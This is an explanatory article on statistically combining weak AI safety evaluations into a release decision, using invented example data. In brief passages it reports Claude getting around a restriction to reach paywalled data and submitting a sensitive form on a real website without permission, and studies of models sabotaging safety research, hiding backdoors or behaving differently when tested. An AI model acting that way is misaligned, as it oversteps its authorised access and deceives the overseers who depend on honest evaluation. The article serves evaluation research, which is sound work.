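# Combining many weak AI safety evaluations into one risk judgment

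## The evaluations, the claim and the decision

An AI safety evaluation, or eval, is a procedure that tests what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the basic form as giving an AI an input and then applying grading logic to the output. Developers run dozens of these tests before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document released with the model, covers safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended) and agentic safety (safety when the model takes many steps with software tools). Outside groups also run tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable models, along with SecureBio and Accenture.

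Somebody then has to use these results to decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or wait. The tests differ in method, size and quality, many are weak, and their results can conflict. Medical statisticians have long had methods for combining many small studies of one treatment. Those methods only partly fit AI evaluations, because a set of evaluations usually measures very different things.

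### What the tests measure

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs alone from evaluations of what happens when people use the model. This distinction matters for risk because a model's output about a pathogen may be correct but useless to an attacker.

Capability tests examine a model's outputs. An evaluator might ask a chatbot what makes a virus virulent, or what the protocol is for a particular virology experiment. Many capability tests are benchmarks, which use a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule across many models. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into getting a model to show what it can do. Capability results are mainly used to decide how strong the safeguards must be. If a model fails at the dangerous task even with expert help, light safeguards may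 be enough. When tests are inconclusive, developers have tended to add safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies doing so in 2025, when testing could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Safety evaluations can test what a model is able to do (its capabilities) or what it tends to do (its propensities). In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested propensities for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. Results like these can help a developer decide how much freedom to give a model, inside and outside the company, and whether it needs more training first. Anthropic's guidance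 *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) uses "safety eval" only for tests of propensity and of how severe the resulting harm would be, not for tests of specific capabilities. A wider definition that includes capability tests is more useful for release decisions, which draw on both.

Safeguards are meant to prevent a capable model from causing harm. They include training that makes the model refuse, and classifiers that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. A safeguard test measures how often these layers fail. In red teaming, people or automated systems try to get past the safeguards by any method they can find. Such methods are called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks and has hundreds of participants. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of developing an internal method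 that would match or exceed all the participants combined. It declared the goal complete in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Red-team results always depend on the attackers' skill and effort. A result of "no jailbreak found" is much stronger evidence that a classifier is ready if specialists searched for ten weeks than if hobbyists gave up after ten hours.

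Human uplift trials come closer to measuring the harm itself. One group attempts a task with the model, another without it, and the evaluator compares their speed or success. For a developer worried about weapons, the difference bears directly on whether releasing the model would make an attack easier for an unskilled person. But participants vary a great deal. CSET cites a RAND study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model. In a small trial, these differences can hide a real benefit from the model or make it seem to help when it doesn't.

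Staff surveys are a cheaper but less reliable way to measure how much a model speeds up a developer's own research. Developers want to know this because a model that automates AI research could quickly lead to more dangerous successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold for such automation. A blog post, gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), relays productivity gains that Anthropic staff reported for Claude Opus 4.6, ranging from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. The post wrongly concludes that the model at worst doubles a researcher's output. The lowest reported gain was 30%, and a median of 100% means that half the answers were at or below a doubling. A few very high answers pull the mean up. The figures are also people's impressions of their own speed, with no comparison group.

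Records of use come from real conditions, which no simulated test can fully reproduce. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. Between June and October 2026, the method exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Records also cover actions that models take unprompted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting around a restriction to reach paywalled data. Anthropic judged the impact of the known cases minimal. Developers can respond to such records by tightening safeguards, withdrawing a feature or changing the tests for the next model. However, most records arrive too late to inform the release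 decision on the model that produced them, and they contain only what the monitoring caught.

### A claim about a use

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful chat requests, scores 60% on a virology benchmark, and withstands three weeks of red teaming. Averaging these results would be meaningless. Evaluators can combine them as evidence only after specifying a claim about risk that the results might support or undermine, and the use that the claim covers.

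A developer might claim that a novice using its model through a public app gains no substantial help towards a biological weapon beyond what a web search offers. The virology score matters to this claim because the model's knowledge of virology limits how much help it could give, and the red-team result matters because the novice would have to get past the safeguards. An uplift trial would test the claim most directly, while the survey of staff productivity is irrelevant. If the developer instead plans to publish the model's weights, the files that anyone can download and run, the red-team result provides almost no support for the claim, because users can remove the safeguards. The claim may still be true, but other evaluations would have to support it.

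Several groups have reached the same starting point in different ways. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper by practitioners, begins evaluation design with threat modelling, which means working out who could cause what harm and how. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions that connect their tests to a conclusion about safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors verify or falsify a developer's safety claims one at a time.

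For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* uses eight such claims, all numbered, to assess misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the expected harm from already known misalignment is low. A third is that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed. Four further claims support this third one. The company's alignment tests bear on one of the four, and experience with earlier models supports another. A good score on those tests therefore strengthens only one part of the argument.

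A well-run test can still fail to support the claim it is used for. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, a biochemist's essay on reading evaluations as laboratory experiments, Batalis (2026) describes a model that finds errors that evaluators planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model could help someone whose experiment has just failed. The two abilities may overlap, but it would take another experiment to measure how much. Batalis recommends asking, as scientific journal clubs do, what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

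The most common claim in this field is comparative. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evals someone built, according to its November guidance. Comparison is practical because both models can face the same tasks and grader, and some errors in the test will affect both scores about equally. But it assumes that the predecessor was acceptable. People also often give a more capable model different work. If they give it longer and riskier tasks, it can cause more total harm even with a lower rate of unsafe behaviour per task.

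### What makes an evaluation weak

An evaluation is weak for a given claim when its result would be much the same whether the claim were true or false. The usual causes are few trials, doubtful scoring, unrealistic settings and a score with no stated link to harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in 210 safety benchmarks. They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicative.

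| Feature of the benchmark | Number of 210 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uses fixed, pre-defined data | 186 | 89% |
| Covers only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Reduces safety to pass or fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges only | 143 | 68% |
| Grades the severity of harm | 36 | 17% |
| Grades severity and gives a principled reason for the grades | 14 | 7% |

The easiest weakness to see is a small number of trials. If the old model behaves unsafely in one of 20 runs and the new one in three of 20, the rate has tripled, but chance alone could easily explain the difference. Agent tests are especially likely to have too few trials because a single run may take hours. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks typically provide a single figure without an uncertainty range, although 94% include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer.

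Scoring is harder to check. Human graders are slow, so evaluators often have a second language model mark the answers, and that model's errors pass into the result. Yu and colleagues built a demonstration benchmark on conversations with American teenagers about mental health, and their automated grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled answers. With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be below 60% or close to 90%. The grader and the expert disagreed mostly where the expert read a meaning beyond the explicit words, and in conversations about suicide, much of the danger lies in what is implied.

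Pass or fail scoring creates a different problem, because a mildly offensive joke and a usable recipe for a toxin can each count as one failure. A failure rate is still a sensible measure when the claim is about how often a model does one well-defined thing, such as deleting files without permission.

A test's setting can be obviously unrealistic, for example when a benchmark consists of single questions but the product holds long conversations or runs software for hours. A test can also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently (evaluation awareness), which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common.

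The remaining problem is how a score relates to harm in the world. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users, since nobody has established how the scale relates to harm. As a partial remedy, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that contain such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content, so its failure rates were 2.2% and 15.2%, a sevenfold difference. In a large sample of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and sexual ones 5.93%. The products are 0.000011 for self-harm and 0.0090 for sexual content, or roughly one query in 90,000 and one in 110, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper gives the second product as 0.0012, which does not match its own inputs.) These products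 estimate only how often failures occur, while risk also depends on how severe they are, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than a great many about sex.

The review gives every benchmark equal weight, regardless of how many developers use it, and does not cover the private tests that companies run before a release. Its percentages describe published benchmarks, so a particular developer's evidence could be better or worse.

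### Odds, errors and ratios

Combining results from several evaluations requires a common unit. An effect size measures how large a difference is, on a scale that the evaluations can share. A convenient effect size for comparing how often two models behave unsafely is based on odds, which are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not.

Suppose an old model behaves unsafely in 20 of 200 trials and a new model in 30 of 200. The old model's odds of unsafe behavior are 20/180, or 0.11, and the new model's are 30/170, or 0.18. Dividing the new odds by the old gives an odds ratio of 1.59. The natural logarithm of that, 0.46, is the log odds ratio. A log odds ratio of zero means no difference between the models. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so doubling the odds gives +0.69 and halving them gives −0.69.

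A log odds ratio does not show the rate a model started from. Doubling the odds gives a log odds ratio of 0.69 whether unsafe behaviour rises from 1% to about 2% or from 40% to about 57%. Estimating how many extra incidents to expect therefore requires the original rates.

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. For a log odds ratio from two separate sets of trials, the usual approximation uses the four counts:

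$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{180} + \frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{170}} \approx 0.31$$

The smallest counts dominate the sum, so a test with thousands of trials but only three unsafe outcomes is much less precise than its size suggests.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.14 to 1.07. In odds ratios that is 0.87 to 2.90, so the data are compatible with a slightly safer model and with one whose odds of unsafe behaviour have nearly tripled. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Four times as many trials at the same rates would halve the standard error and narrow the interval to between 0.16 and 0.76. The interval accounts only for chance, so if the grader systematically misses one kind of unsafe answer, more trials will narrow the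 interval without correcting that error.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result counts for or against a claim. It is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. If a red team breaks through within a week on 60% of unsafe models and 20% of acceptable ones, a break has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, and is evidence that the model is unsafe. A week without a break has a ratio of 40/80, or 0.5, and is somewhat weaker evidence that the model is acceptable. A result with a ratio of 1 carries no information. The two percentages are hard to estimate because nobody has a large stock of models already known to be unsafe or acceptable to test a red team on, so in practice they are often somebody's judgment.

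### Eight invented tests

The data below are invented. A developer plans to replace its public assistant, which answers questions in chat and carries out tasks with software tools, with a new model for the same use. The claim is that the new model behaves unsafely no more often than its predecessor in this use.

Both models take eight tests. Four measure how often a model complies with a chat request it should refuse, and four measure how often it takes a harmful step while working as an agent. A positive log odds ratio means the new model is worse.

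| Test | Kind | Log odds ratio | Odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat 1 | Chat refusal | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Chat 2 | Chat refusal | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Chat 3 | Chat refusal | −0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Chat 4 | Chat refusal | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Agent 1 | Agent task | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.50 |
| Agent 2 | Agent task | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.50 |
| Agent 3 | Agent task | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.50 |
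| Agent 4 | Agent task | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.50 |

The standard errors indicate roughly how large the tests were. If both models behaved unsafely in about 10% of trials, a standard error of 0.25 would require roughly 360 trials per model, and one of 0.5 roughly 90. The standard errors are on the log scale and apply to the third column; the odds ratios are included only to make the table easier to read. The table doesn't show how severe the unsafe acts were, how the assistant's work is divided between chat and agent tasks, or whether any of the tests share prompts or a grader.

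## How much a single weak evaluation can show

The best result a safety test can give is no unsafe behaviour, but the log odds ratio does not work in that case. Its standard error includes one divided by the number of unsafe outcomes, which is zero. An evaluator can still use the likelihood ratio to work out how much evidence a clean result provides.

### The evidence in a clean result

Suppose an evaluator gives a model *n* prompts and finds no harmful answer. If each answer has probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

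Call the harm rate of an unsafe model *p*₁ and that of an acceptable model *p*₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

$$LR = \frac{(1-p_1)^n}{(1-p_0)^n} = \left[\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right]^n \approx e^{-n(p_1-p_0)}$$

The approximation holds when both rates are small. Its exponent, *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀), is how many more harmful answers the evaluator would expect from the unsafe model than from the safe one. If that number is well below one, seeing no harmful answers is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

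Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model to 0.05%, the test would produce an average of 0.52 harmful answers from the first and 0.26 from the second. A clean result, meaning no harmful answers, is therefore 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe before the test (the prior odds) by this likelihood ratio gives the odds after it (the posterior odds). Someone who began with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe would lower it to 44%.

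The same result also gives an upper bound on the harm rate, without any need for a second hypothesis. The evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* For 520 clean prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the formula to calculate how many clean trials are needed to bound the rate below a given level. The number is 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

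The 0.57% figure is an upper bound on the model's harm rate, not an estimate of it. A model with a higher rate would pass all 520 prompts less than 5% of the time, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time. If users sent that second model a million requests like those in the test, it would give about a thousand harmful answers.

### How many prompts a claim needs

Kaur calculates how many clean, independent trials various standards of evidence require. The table assumes that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one, because 50% is the reduction that safety reports most often claim. Each column is for a different harm rate in the unsafe model.

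| Standard for a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Unsafe model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many prompts for equally strong evidence. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If an unsafe model commits a harm 1% of the time, a run on AdvBench with no harmful responses cuts the odds that the model is unsafe more than tenfold, which is useful evidence. Such a run on any of the eight suites would not halve the odds for a harm at 0.01%. Which row an evaluator needs depends on how much harm releasing an unsafe model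 would do.

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against both treating every clean benchmark as proof of safety and dismissing benchmarks altogether. The argument is sound, but the point at which testing becomes hopeless is less firm. Kaur sets it by assuming that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, in which case no clean result can halve the odds for harms rarer than about 0.0014%. A developer with an automated pipeline could generate far more prompts than that, but it would be much harder to make them independent or to grade all the answers accurately enough to catch one harmful answer in 70,000.

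Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Kaur simulated a comparison between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with a 0.5% rate, and counted how often a standard significance test detected the difference (the test's power). With 520 prompts per model, the number in AdvBench, power was 23%, so a developer that runs AdvBench on two such models will usually miss the improvement. With 2,100 prompts per model, power was 59%, and reaching the customary 80% would take about 3,700.

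### One harmful answer against none

Now suppose that the 520 prompts produce exactly one harmful answer. The likelihood ratio becomes

$$LR = \frac{p_1}{p_0}\left[\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right]^{n-1}$$

The harmful answer doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, since *p*₁ is twice *p*₀, and the 519 harmless ones pull the odds back down. Kaur gives the strength of the two results in bits. As likelihood ratios they are:

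| Harm rate if unsafe | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.995 |

At a rate of 0.133%, a clean run divides the odds by 1.41 and a single harmful answer multiplies them by 1.41, so the two results are equally strong evidence. Below that rate, the harmful answer is stronger evidence than the clean run, and the gap widens quickly as the rate falls. At 0.01%, a harmful answer nearly doubles the odds, while a clean run hardly changes them. The rate at which the two results are equally strong is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

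Kaur adds that above the crossing point a clean run is the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4 at a harm rate of 1%. The arithmetic is right, but in the top two rows of the table a clean run and a single harmful answer both favour the acceptable hypothesis. At 1%, an unsafe model would give about five harmful answers in 520 and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful answer is mildly reassuring. A clean run outweighs a failure that points towards danger only at harm rates between 0.133% and about 0.27%.

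### What the numbers depend on

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the choice of hypotheses. If an acceptable model never gives a harmful answer, the clean run on 520 prompts has a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77. If "unsafe" means a rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.1%, the ratio is 0.009, and the run cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of more than 100. A developer could make the result look worthless or nearly decisive by choosing the hypotheses after seeing it. The rates have to come from the claim being tested, and evaluators should set them before they run the test.

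Unsafe models are also unlikely to share a single rate of misbehavior. If half of them have a rate of 1% and half a rate of 0.1%, while acceptable models have a rate of 0.05%, the clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.39. The 1% models would pass only about once in 190 attempts, but the 0.1% models would pass more often than not. A clean benchmark is therefore much better at ruling out models that misbehave often than models that rarely do.

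The same sensitivity affects tests that do find failures. In the invented data, Agent 1 has a log odds ratio of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.5. Assuming the random error follows a bell curve, this result is 3.5 times as probable if the new model has double the old one's odds of unsafe behaviour as it is if there is no difference. But it is only 0.97 times as probable if the odds have risen fivefold as it is if there is no difference, so it provides almost no evidence for choosing between those two possibilities.

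Kaur had to assume the harm rates because published estimates for the most capable models are sparse. Harm rates also depend on the grader. A strict grader that counts borderline answers will record a higher rate, which makes a clean result more informative, although the claim is then partly about borderline answers. A clean result from a lenient grader is less informative. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the harm rate from 520 clean prompts is 1.15% instead of 0.57%.

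According to *R-BED*, the rule of three requires that trials be independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Benchmarks often meet neither condition. Prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so 520 of them carry less information than 520 independent ones. Kaur also compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

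Trials are especially easy to miscount in red teaming. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. Counting the messages as a hundred trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

How much a clean record shows about an agent's risk depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Evaluators often split a long dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one, because complete successes are too rare to count. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones and ten failed runs at each. The paper calculates how many milestone attempts the agent can make in deployment while the evaluator can still say, with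 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the prepared states, and the milestone test does not check this.

### Why a null result needs a positive control

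When a red team or an audit finds nothing, the model may be fine or the search may be poor.

Laboratories deal with this problem by running a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test is meant to detect. For an AI evaluation, the control is a model known to have the dangerous trait. The evaluator runs the whole procedure on it repeatedly and records how often the procedure raises the alarm. Call this rate *q*₁, and call the alarm rate on acceptable models *q*₀. The likelihood ratio of *n* independent searches that all find nothing has the same form as before:

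$$LR = \left[\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right]^n$$

In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that fails has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. At the failure rates used earlier, 0.1% and 0.05%, about 4,400 clean prompts would give equally strong evidence, so a good search can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts.

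This result depends on the campaign's success rate against acceptable models as well as its 90% detection rate. If the campaign also succeeds against 90% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and a failed campaign is no evidence. If it succeeds against 85% of them, five failed campaigns together have a ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than a single failed campaign in the original case. Published attack success rates usually don't include the rate against acceptable models. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models with known traits, but almost none report how often their procedures detect those traits.

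Researchers create such controls by deliberately planting a trait in a model. They call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as mice and flies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of models with hidden backdoors, which make them behave harmfully only after a specific trigger. Researchers can then test whether a safety method finds the backdoors.

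A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore requires that a model with a planted behaviour reliably show it, keep its general abilities, and avoid obvious artificial signs in its text or internal activity. Four of the earlier projects that the paper compares against these requirements measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none of them fully reported whether the model's internal activity looked natural. If a planted behaviour leaves artificial signs, a high detection rate on it could greatly overstate the chance of catching one that arose in ordinary training.

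Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem. The control may misbehave openly while the model under test recognises the evaluation and holds back. If this cuts the true detection rate from 90% to 30%, with false alarms still at 10%, the likelihood ratio of a failed search rises from 0.11 to 0.78, so the failed search provides about as little evidence as the 520 clean prompts.

Controls need enough trials too. If a procedure catches the planted trait in 18 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 68% to 99%. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a single search that finds nothing could have a likelihood ratio anywhere from 0.35 to 0.01.

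Measuring the false alarm rate is harder still, because evaluators need models they know to be acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on the rate, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious figure. The rate is easier to measure for safeguards, because harmless requests are plentiful. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' biological designs, points out that a screen that refuses everything would pass any red-team test, so it also reports results on harmless material. The system wrongly flagged 6.8% of 605 benign genes and refused none of 288 legitimate research requests, which puts an upper limit of about 1% on its refusal rate for such requests.

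### What one success can settle

Showing that a model *can* do something takes far less evidence, because one genuine success is enough, however many failures came before it. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio of a reproduced success at 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the probability that the procedure would report a success for a model that lacks the ability. If a grading error, a leaked answer or unnoticed human help would produce a false success 1% of the time, the ratio is 100. A failure to find the ability has a ratio close to 1 if even a model with the ability would rarely show it.

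For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that a model must break into on its own. Unlike the institute's easier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, while the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

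| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. One verified run would have shown that the ability exists. The repetitions show that it is reliable on the test network, since they put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. They show much less about other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

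The test conditions limit what the success shows. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. No security team was watching or responding, the models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although it gave them no login credentials. The runs therefore show that the models can take over such a network from a partial foothold. It remains untested whether they could do so from outside or while defenders tried to stop them.

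Even with these limits, the result matters for a release decision. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them, which a test on a single simulated network cannot establish. The second is that, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target. Success on Zero Energy is direct evidence of the second, and the institute said its results supported the Critical rating. Once a developer accepts that a model has such an ability, the case for releasing it must rest on safeguards and on who gets access.

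GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that Zero Energy was not so easy that any recent model could solve it, which makes the Astra results more informative. They are weaker evidence about Sol itself, since the institute said that more time, a larger token budget or different prompting might have changed the outcome. GPT-6 Astra also failed 140 of 226 challenges in one test suite, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular. Those failures would have been weak evidence that it could not take over a hardened network.

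A single success shows much less when the claim is about how often something happens. If the new assistant in the invented example deletes a user's files without permission during Agent 3, it clearly can do so. But the claim is that it behaves unsafely no more often than its predecessor, which may also have deleted files. Testing that claim requires comparing the two models' rates of unsafe behavior.

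## Counting passes and failures

A single weak test rarely establishes how often a model misbehaves, so evaluators run many. The simplest way to combine the results is to count them. A developer can count the tests the model passed, the tests that showed a statistically significant problem, or the tests whose results leaned towards "worse". It can also let any one failure block the release (a veto), or rank several models on each test and average the ranks. These methods need little information and are easy to explain, but some are much less reliable than others.

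### The share of tests passed

A pass rate depends heavily on what counts as a pass. In the invented data, if a pass means doing no worse than the old model, the new model passes the four chat tests and fails the four agent tests, a rate of 50%. If a pass means not doing *significantly* worse, it passes all eight.

By the usual convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large, in either direction, if the two models were equal. For a log odds ratio, this means an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. None of the eight results in the invented data is significant, because the most extreme, Agent 2 and Agent 4, are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 standard errors from zero.

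The second definition of a pass makes small tests easier to pass. With a standard error of 0.5, the new model fails an agent test only if its measured odds of unsafe behaviour are at least 2.7 times the old model's. If the developer ran half as many trials, that threshold would rise to 4.0 times.

The pass rate also depends on the mix of tests. If the developer added four more chat tests with similar results, the pass rate under the first definition would rise from 50% to 67%, although the new model would be no safer as an agent.

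### Why counting significant results fails

Reviewers of scientific research long used a similar count. *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis* (Bushman and Wang, 2009) describes the conventional procedure, in which the reviewer sorts studies into significantly positive, significantly negative and non-significant, and takes the largest group as the overall finding.

The classic objection comes from the statisticians Hedges and Olkin, in *Vote counting methods in research synthesis* (1980). Suppose a new model really is less safe than the old one, and each of 10 independent tests has a 30% chance of detecting this. The chance that most of them detect it is

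$$P(X \ge 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{10-k} \approx 4.7\%$$

If each of 30 tests has a 30% chance of detecting a difference, the chance that at least 16 detect it is 0.6%. Adding tests makes a majority count less reliable in this case, because the share of significant results approaches 30%, which is below half. More tests help only if each has a better than even chance of detecting the difference. At 60% per test, the chance that most tests detect it rises from 63% with 10 tests to 82% with 30.

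A 30% chance of detection is realistic. *What Meta-Analyses Reveal about the Replicability of Psychological Research* (Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos, 2017) reports a typical chance of about 36% across 200 areas of psychology. In Kaur's simulated comparison of two models, a test the size of AdvBench had a 23% chance of detecting the difference. If 10 such tests compared the same two models, the chance that most would show a significant difference is 1.3%.

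It is a mistake to compare the number of significant results with half the tests. If the models were equal, only about 5% of tests would give a significant result, and 10 independent tests would give three or more only about 1% of the time. Three significant results out of 10 are therefore fairly strong evidence of a difference, but someone using a majority count would conclude that there is none.

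The table compares three ways of using the same 10 tests. It assumes that all 10 measure the same true difference with equal precision, and that each alone has a 30% chance of detecting it.

| Method | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---:|
| Require most tests to be significant | 4.7% |
| Test whether the directions are lopsided | 83% |
| Average the effect sizes | 99.5% |

The Cochrane Handbook is the standard manual for reviews of medical trials. In its chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable". They also warn against counting votes by accident, with phrases such as "most studies found". A developer who writes that most evaluations showed no significant increase in risk is counting votes in the same way.

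### Counting directions

The handbook accepts counting how many results favour each side when the studies don't report enough to calculate effect sizes and their precision, or report them in incompatible ways. The reviewer records only which side each result favours, ignoring statistical significance. If there is no real difference, each direction is equally likely, and a sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

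McKenzie and Brennan give a worked example with invented data in which 10 of 12 studies favour midwife-led care. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.039, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of studies that would favour midwife-led care is 55% to 95%. This is reasonable evidence of an effect, but the interval is too wide to show much about how consistent the effect is, and the test does not measure its size.

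The eight AI tests split four to four, and the confidence interval for the share favouring the new model is 22% to 78%. A seven-to-one split would still have a p-value of 0.07. With five or fewer tests, even a unanimous result cannot be significant at the 5% level.

Direction counts suit some of the evidence on AI models because benchmarks often publish a single score for each model with no uncertainty range. But they count a large, precise test the same as a small one, and a slight improvement the same as a large deterioration. For example, Chat 2's log odds ratio of −0.2 and Agent 2's of 0.9 cancel out. Each test should also contribute only one result, because several scores from the same test are not independent.

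When effect sizes are available but their standard errors are not, the handbook suggests reporting the median and the range. For the eight tests, the median log odds ratio is 0.2 (an odds ratio of 1.22), and the range is −0.4 to 0.9. The range is more useful here than the median, which falls in a gap between −0.2 and 0.6 where no test gave a result.

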